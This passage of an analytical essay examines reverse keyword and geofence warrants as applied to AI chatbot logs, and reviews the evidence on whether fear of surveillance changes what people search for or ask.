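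Three of the seven justices thought the search was unconstitutional, though one of them, Justice Maria Berkenkotter, agreed that the evidence was admissible because the police had acted in good faith. Justice Monica Márquez argued in dissent that if Seymour had a privacy interest in his searches, so did every other Google user, and the police had ordered a search of a billion people without probable cause for any of them. The majority replied that Seymour could assert only his own rights, which leaves only the company to object on behalf of the other users.

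Under a footnote in the majority opinion, police may not ask who looked up a place of worship or a doctor's office unless the address is connected to a crime. The same limit applies to any other keyword, and it would matter for chatbots. According to another footnote, Google had not requested the hearing that Colorado gives booksellers before police search their customers' records. An AI company that received a similar warrant in Colorado could request one.

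### The Fifth Circuit's ban

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi went much further in 2024, in a case about location data. In February 2018 robbers attacked a postal driver behind a rural Mississippi post office and took $60,706. Video suggested that one of them had been using a phone. Nine months later, postal inspectors still had no suspects and obtained a geofence warrant. The evidence it produced helped convict three men.

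The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Smith* (2024) held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. To answer one, Google had to search all 592 million accounts that had Location History switched on. The government argued that it had asked only for data tied to one crime at one place and time. The judges replied that the search was broad even if the results were narrow. They also cited the legal scholar Stephen Henderson's argument against letting probable cause attach to a whole database. Under that rule, a prosecutor sure that some customer of a bank was cheating on his taxes could search every customer's records, and a bigger database would always be easier to justify searching than a small one.

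The evidence came in anyway, again because the officers had acted in good faith.

Kerr (2024), in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants*, called the ruling astonishing and warned that it might shut down "a lot more". The law firm WilmerHale, in a note to clients titled *The Impact and Future of the Fifth Circuit’s New Hard-Line Stance* (2024), also wrote that a broad reading could reach many common police searches. To comply with the Sherlock Holmes warrant, OpenAI presumably had to look through a great many users' chats to find the right one, which would make the warrant invalid under that part of the court's reasoning. But the judges also complained that geofence warrants contain no description of the suspect, and the Sherlock Holmes warrant described him precisely. A Texas judge asked to approve a similar warrant could find support in the opinion for either approving or refusing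 it.

Henderson's argument is the better basis for a rule. It would bar a search that relies on the size of the crowd, and could allow one that relies on evidence about a particular person whom the police can describe but not name. The Fifth Circuit's point about 592 million accounts is a weaker basis, because it would make the legality of a search depend on how a company organises its files. If OpenAI kept an index of every phrase, its computers could find the Sherlock Holmes question without opening anyone else's chats, yet the police would learn the same thing.

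### What Chatrie sent back

The U.S. Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the Chatrie warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit must decide whether each of the warrant's three steps (the anonymous list, the wider tracking and the naming) had probable cause and was particular enough. Chatrie's lawyers compare the first step to a general warrant. The government says it had probable cause to believe that Google held information that would help solve the robbery.

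The justices gave the lower court little help with this disagreement. They said a magistrate must find a fair probability that "the place searched" holds evidence, but did not say whether that place is Google's whole database or each account in it. They also said that particularity depends on the technology and on how much time and space a search covers, which is closer to Kerr's position. His brief argued that a geofence warrant with tight limits on time and space is lawful, that the first step in Chatrie met this test, and that it was unclear whether the second did.

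A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported on 20 October that the court had set the case for argument. No ruling had appeared by early December. The judges could again avoid the question by relying on good faith.

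Google can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History, because it moved that data from its servers to users' devices in July 2025. Chat logs mostly remain on company servers, so the ruling may matter more for searches by phrase than for searches by location.

### Crimes with no other lead

The police case for these warrants is strongest where ordinary investigation has failed. In Denver, detectives investigating five deaths had nothing left to try. The Pennsylvania police in Kurtz had no suspect until Google answered their warrant. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit wrote of Chatrie that officers were "out of traditional leads", according to EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered*. Without these warrants, some people who commit serious crimes would never face trial. Police can also argue that a computer's search for one address disturbs innocent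 people less than detectives knocking on every door in the street.

But police did not use geofence warrants only in desperate cases. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police used some to investigate stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows. The Fifth Circuit noted that many did not lead to arrests and some swept in innocent bystanders. Pfefferkorn expects demands to AI companies to grow in the same way once investigators learn that the companies will comply.

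Opponents object that the police search everyone's records to find one person's. Márquez's argument is stronger for chats than for Google searches. Software can find an address by matching characters, and the Colorado majority relied on how little the computer had to examine. Someone may ask a chatbot how to start a fire in many different ways, so police would soon want to search by meaning, using software that interprets each conversation to identify matches. Such a search would examine far more of what people wrote and would be wrong more often.

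Such a search would also find people other than the culprit. Suppose the detective had never heard of Maya and asked OpenAI for everyone in her city who had asked about those pills that weekend. The list would include her, a nurse and perhaps some frightened parents, but the friend who handed out the pills might not be on it. EFF worries about searches for a politician's name, or a geofence drawn near a protest, because the government would learn from the list who holds an opinion.

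A sensible rule would depend on what the police know about the person. If they have evidence that the culprit typed particular words, as in the Sherlock Holmes case, a judge can treat the words as a description of him. If they only suppose that a culprit would have typed them, the judge should ask how many innocent people probably did too, and refuse the warrant unless the date and place narrow the group to a handful. The officers should then have to return to the judge for each name, a step the Chatrie warrant did not require. The Denver warrant is a close case even under this rule, because detectives had no proof that the arsonists had searched for anything, and the majority itself called their premise debatable.

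### Bills to ban or limit reverse warrants

Legislators have done little. Congress had taken no position on geofence warrants when the Fifth Circuit ruled on them in 2024, although Representative Kelly Armstrong had told Google's chief executive at a 2020 hearing that people would be "terrified" to learn how the warrants worked.

In New York, state senator Zellnor Myrie and assembly member Dan Quart began working with civil liberties groups in 2020 on a bill to ban both geofence and keyword warrants. It did not pass in its first session, and supporters have since reintroduced it. A 2023 California bill to ban both kinds of demand, partly to protect people seeking abortions, also failed. Utah passed a law in 2023 that limits geofence warrants but doesn't cover keyword searches. It requires a warrant for this kind of location data and makes the company withhold identities at first, much as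 Google's own procedure did.

A bill that forbids any demand for unidentified people who typed particular words would have blocked the warrant in the Sherlock Holmes case, even though the agents were looking for one man and had good evidence against him. A better bill would forbid demands for everyone who typed a phrase but allow a warrant for a single person whom the police can already connect to both the crime and the words. It should also cover AI assistants by name, since a statute that mentions only search engines would leave a court to decide whether a prompt is a search.

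## Whether fear of being read changes what people ask

Librarians keep reading records secret partly because they believe that people stop asking questions when they think someone is watching. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear keeps people from lawful reading or speech. EFF writes that without privacy protections, chatbot users "would be chilled" in learning and seeking help, but it offers no data. The best data are about Wikipedia and Google and come from the summer of 2013.

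### Wikipedia after the Snowden leak

That June, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records and obtaining data from internet companies such as Google. Millions of people learned this within days, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after the news.

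*Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, made the best-known comparison. Penney took 48 words listed under terrorism, such as "jihad" and "dirty bomb", from a list that Department of Homeland Security staff watch for on social media. He counted monthly views of the matching English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, which came to more than 81 million in all.

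Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the leak and another to the months after it:

views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (0 before June 2013, 1 afterwards) + *d* × (months since June 2013)

Here *b* is the trend before the leak, *c* is the sudden change in June and *d* is the change in trend afterwards. A chilling effect would make *c* negative, and a lasting one would probably make *d* negative too.

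Penney found a sudden drop of almost a million views, more than 30 per cent of May's total, but no significant change in trend. He then removed the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza. Without it, the drop was just under 25 per cent, but the trend reversed, from growing by about 41,000 views a month to falling by about 26,000. Removing the article was reasonable, but his evidence for a lasting effect depends on that choice.

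Overall traffic to English Wikipedia also fell by 15 per cent that June, so the leak could account for about ten percentage points of the drop. To check whether the drop was specific to sensitive subjects, Penney ran the same model on other groups of articles.

| Articles | Sudden drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| The 30 most sensitive terrorism articles | 26% |
| Articles on domestic security, such as government agencies | 19%, not statistically significant |
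| Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The gap between the first two rows is seven points, but it widens to 18 when Penney corrects for the fact that each month's figure tends to resemble the previous one. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of model and comparison group.

Penney also asked 415 paid online participants how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people's online activities. The average answer was 2.62, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is below the midpoint of 3, so on average people said they were slightly more unlikely than likely to avoid the topics, though Penney took the result as a sign that people would avoid them.

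### The dispute over Penney's figures

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015, and its lawyers used Penney as an expert witness. Alan Salzberg, a statistician the Justice Department hired to check Penney's work, argued in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that the decline started before the leak. Of the 48 articles, 35 had their busiest month before May 2013. That doesn't rule out an effect from the leak, because an article that peaked in 2012 could still have lost readers in June 2013.

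Salzberg's better argument was that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 led people to read about jihad and ammonium nitrate, and that their interest would have faded by June even without Snowden's leak. When he moved the break in Penney's model to May, and then to April, he found a statistically significant reversal each time. He also found that people read these articles less in summer, and six of the 15 months after the leak were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before it.

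In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) compared models that placed the break at the rival dates of March, April, May and June, leaving out one month at a time and measuring how well each model fitted the data. The June model fitted better in 46 of 48 comparisons, and removing the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate did not change that. He also objected that Salzberg had illustrated the case with articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which hardly anyone considers sensitive. Views of the four articles that his raters found most sensitive rose until June and then fell.

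Those four articles are about improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, all topics people would look up after a bombing. Penney's test also compares models with a single break. Neither expert ran a fairer test, which would include both a temporary surge after Boston and a drop in June, and measure how much of the drop remains.

Salzberg and Penney also disagreed about whether the effect lasted. Salzberg found that from 2015 to 2018 views were often as high as in the busiest months before the leak. Penney replied that the later counts include mobile readers, whom his own data left out. Salzberg said in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that correcting for this made no difference. He had also pointed out that a list of terms from 2011 goes out of date. For example, it omits Islamic State, whose article later drew more than 600,000 views a month.

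Penney's data are better evidence of a modest drop around the time of the leak than of a permanent one. The suit didn't settle the matter, because the Fourth Circuit ended it in 2021, ruling that continuing would expose state secrets.

### Google searches in eleven countries

Alex Marthews, a privacy advocate, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, studied the same event using Google searches. They tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries, according to their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. Vice reported that nearly 6,000 people rated the terms for sensitivity. Some terms might get a person into trouble with the US government, while others would only embarrass them in front of a friend.

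In the United States, searches for terms of the first kind fell by about 5 per cent, as Tucker explained in a message that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms fell as well. The Boston bombing is unlikely to explain why people abroad looked up fewer embarrassing subjects, so Salzberg's main objection applies less to this study. Maya's question would have fit both categories, since it was about her health and about pills she wasn't supposed to have.

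The study has other weaknesses, several of which Penney lists. The data stop in December 2013. Google's public figures give each term's share of searches on a scale of 0 to 100, so they don't show how many searches disappeared. Some people may have asked a different search engine instead. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) used the phrase "wild exaggeration" for a headline about Americans no longer searching for forbidden words, because total searches had kept rising while the sensitive ones dipped slightly.

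Other researchers have found weaker effects. Penney describes a study by Sören Preibusch, who looked at Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. People changed their behaviour straight after the leak, but the effect "faded quickly". Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert ran an experiment on whether the risk of public embarrassment online makes people conform, and found little sign that it does. But their participants chose whether to accept the exposure, and those who accepted may have been people who behave conventionally anyway.

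### An experiment and a survey of writers

In a 2016 study, Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, tested how a reminder of government surveillance affected 255 people. Some of them read that the NSA monitors what people do online. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State, and said what they thought most Americans believed and whether they would comment on the post or share it. Among people who had the reminder in mind, those who thought their opinion was in the minority were less willing to speak up. The pattern was strongest in people who considered the surveillance necessary.

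Because Stoycheff assigned the reminder at random, the news can't explain her result. But she measured what people said they would do, her sample was small, and the effect appeared only in combination with other beliefs. Posting an opinion under one's own name also differs from asking a chatbot a private question, because friends can see the post, and a person may fear their reaction more than the government's.

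PEN America, a writers' association, surveyed 528 of its American members in October 2013. It reported that 16 per cent had avoided writing or speaking about a particular subject because of surveillance, and another 11 per cent had seriously considered it. About a quarter had avoided certain subjects on the phone or in email. These figures are much higher than Marthews and Tucker's 5 per cent, but they measure how many people ever held back, not how much reading or searching was lost. Writers also have more reason than most people to fear surveillance, the members chose whether to answer, and they knew PEN was campaigning against the NSA's programmes.

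### What ChatGPT users accept and what they do

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful survey of chatbot users. It draws on contextual integrity, a theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in the ways people expect in the setting where they shared it. The survey showed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody obtained their conversations. The recipient, purpose, subject and safeguards varied at random. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it worried them.

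Respondents disliked nearly everything they rated, with an average appropriateness score of 37.6. Who received the conversations and why hardly mattered. A government agency scored 0.2 points lower than a hospital, and "fighting terrorism" scored 1.4 points lower than improving the product, both within the margin of error. Safeguards had a small but detectable effect. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the score by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance, and leaving personal details in the conversations lowered it by 2.0.

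Tran and colleagues conclude that people care more about procedure than about who gets the data, but respondents may instead have stopped noticing the details while reading 30 similar paragraphs in about 20 minutes. Either way, the survey can't show whether users would accept disclosure to the police, because no scenario mentioned the police, a crime or a warrant. A judge's approval is itself a safeguard, and whether it raises the score is worth testing.

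The strongest evidence against a large chilling effect is how the same 300 people use chatbots. Of the group, 82 per cent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than said so of their emails. On average, the group doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47 per cent had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 per cent their finances and 26 per cent their mental health.

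But the survey included only people who use ChatGPT, so it missed anyone who avoided it entirely out of fear. It also asked whether people had ever raised a subject, not what they left out. If Maya had remembered a headline about police reading chats, she might still have asked about her racing heart but not mentioned the pills. She would have received worse advice, and a researcher counting health conversations would have seen no change.

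Uncertainty may make people more cautious than a clear rule would. Cheon and colleagues found that the companies don't publish their thresholds for reporting users to the police. A careful user therefore has to guess, and may avoid harmless subjects that seem close to dangerous ones.

An experiment could test this by telling some users that the government may obtain their chats, then comparing their questions with those of other users. No published study appears to have done so.

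### Why growth in total use settles little

Fear has not stopped people from using chatbots. Tran and colleagues report that ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in 2025, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion in September 2026. In between, the press covered the court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, the Heppner ruling and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, stress that the court order overrode users' privacy settings. Users who knew this could keep information private only by leaving it out of their chats.

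But total use can grow while people avoid particular subjects. Suppose 400 million people each have 100 conversations a year, five of them about health, for a total of 2 billion health conversations. The next year there are 1.2 billion users, who still have 100 conversations each, but frightening news stories have led them to have only four about health. The total rises to 4.8 billion, but it would have been 6 billion without the fear. Google's figures followed this pattern on a smaller scale in 2013.

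A falling share would not prove that people were afraid, either. New users may want help with homework rather than medical advice, or a news story may send people to ChatGPT to ask about it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to follow the same users before and after a widely reported case. She could compare subjects that might interest a prosecutor, such as drug use, with equally personal ones that carry no legal risk, such as back pain. Abortion is a good test because the same question carries legal risk in only some American states.

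A researcher would also need to know whether people took their questions elsewhere or stopped asking. People who switch to a temporary chat, or to a service whose operator can't read the conversation, protect themselves and still get to ask, while those who stop asking lose the chance of an answer from an assistant.

Only the companies have this information, but they could publish it without exposing anyone. Anthropic's Clio system already uses AI to summarise patterns across conversations, so that its researchers needn't read individual chats. A company could also show a random half of its users a notice that police can obtain chats with a warrant. This experiment would give the clearest answer, but it would be hard to justify for medical questions, because the notice might stop some people in Maya's position from asking for help.

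### Fear as an injury in court

American courts treat this harm inconsistently. To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, meaning that the defendant's conduct has caused her a concrete injury or is about to. Fear of surveillance alone rarely counts as such an injury. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), political activists sued over an Army programme that gathered information on civilian protests, saying that its existence discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific objective harm.

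The Court went further in Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), decided a few months before Snowden's documents appeared. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenging section 702, the foreign-surveillance law, said they had to fly overseas to speak to clients and sources in person because their phone calls might be intercepted. Five justices held that the threat of interception was too speculative and that the travel costs were self-inflicted.

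Penney hoped that studies like his would help future plaintiffs by giving them measurable effects to cite instead of private fears. Such studies might persuade a judge that fear of surveillance is reasonable. But a fall in the views of 48 articles doesn't show that any particular reader stayed away, and even if a plaintiff proves that she changed her behaviour, a court applying Clapper may decide that this was her own choice.

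When the government demands something, courts are more receptive to claims that fear deters people. In Laird, the Court distinguished earlier cases in which the government had regulated, prohibited or compelled something. One was Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), which concerned a law requiring people to write to the Post Office to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The justices struck it down, without needing a study, because anyone would be "likely to feel some inhibition" about asking. Judges have reasoned similarly that other customers might be inhibited when police or prosecutors seek book-buying records, as in the Tattered Cover and Amazon cases.

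Someone who decided not to ask an AI assistant about an overdose because she feared the police could not sue anyone. If she did ask and a detective subpoenaed the conversation, she could go to court, and her lawyer could argue that enforcing the subpoena would frighten other people away from asking about an overdose. The judge would not have to find that she herself was afraid.

The detective's lawyer could cite Wisconsin v. Mitchell, the 1993 case in which the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove his motive. The Court rejected as too speculative the idea that people would censor themselves for fear that their opinions might one day be used against them. The lawyer could add Tran and colleagues' finding that nearly half of ChatGPT's users discuss their health with it while doubting that it is private. Maya's lawyer could answer with the 2013 studies, which measured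 what people looked up rather than what they said about privacy. A judge could reasonably find neither set of evidence conclusive, and the result might then depend on whether the detective has to justify the search or Maya has to prove the harm.
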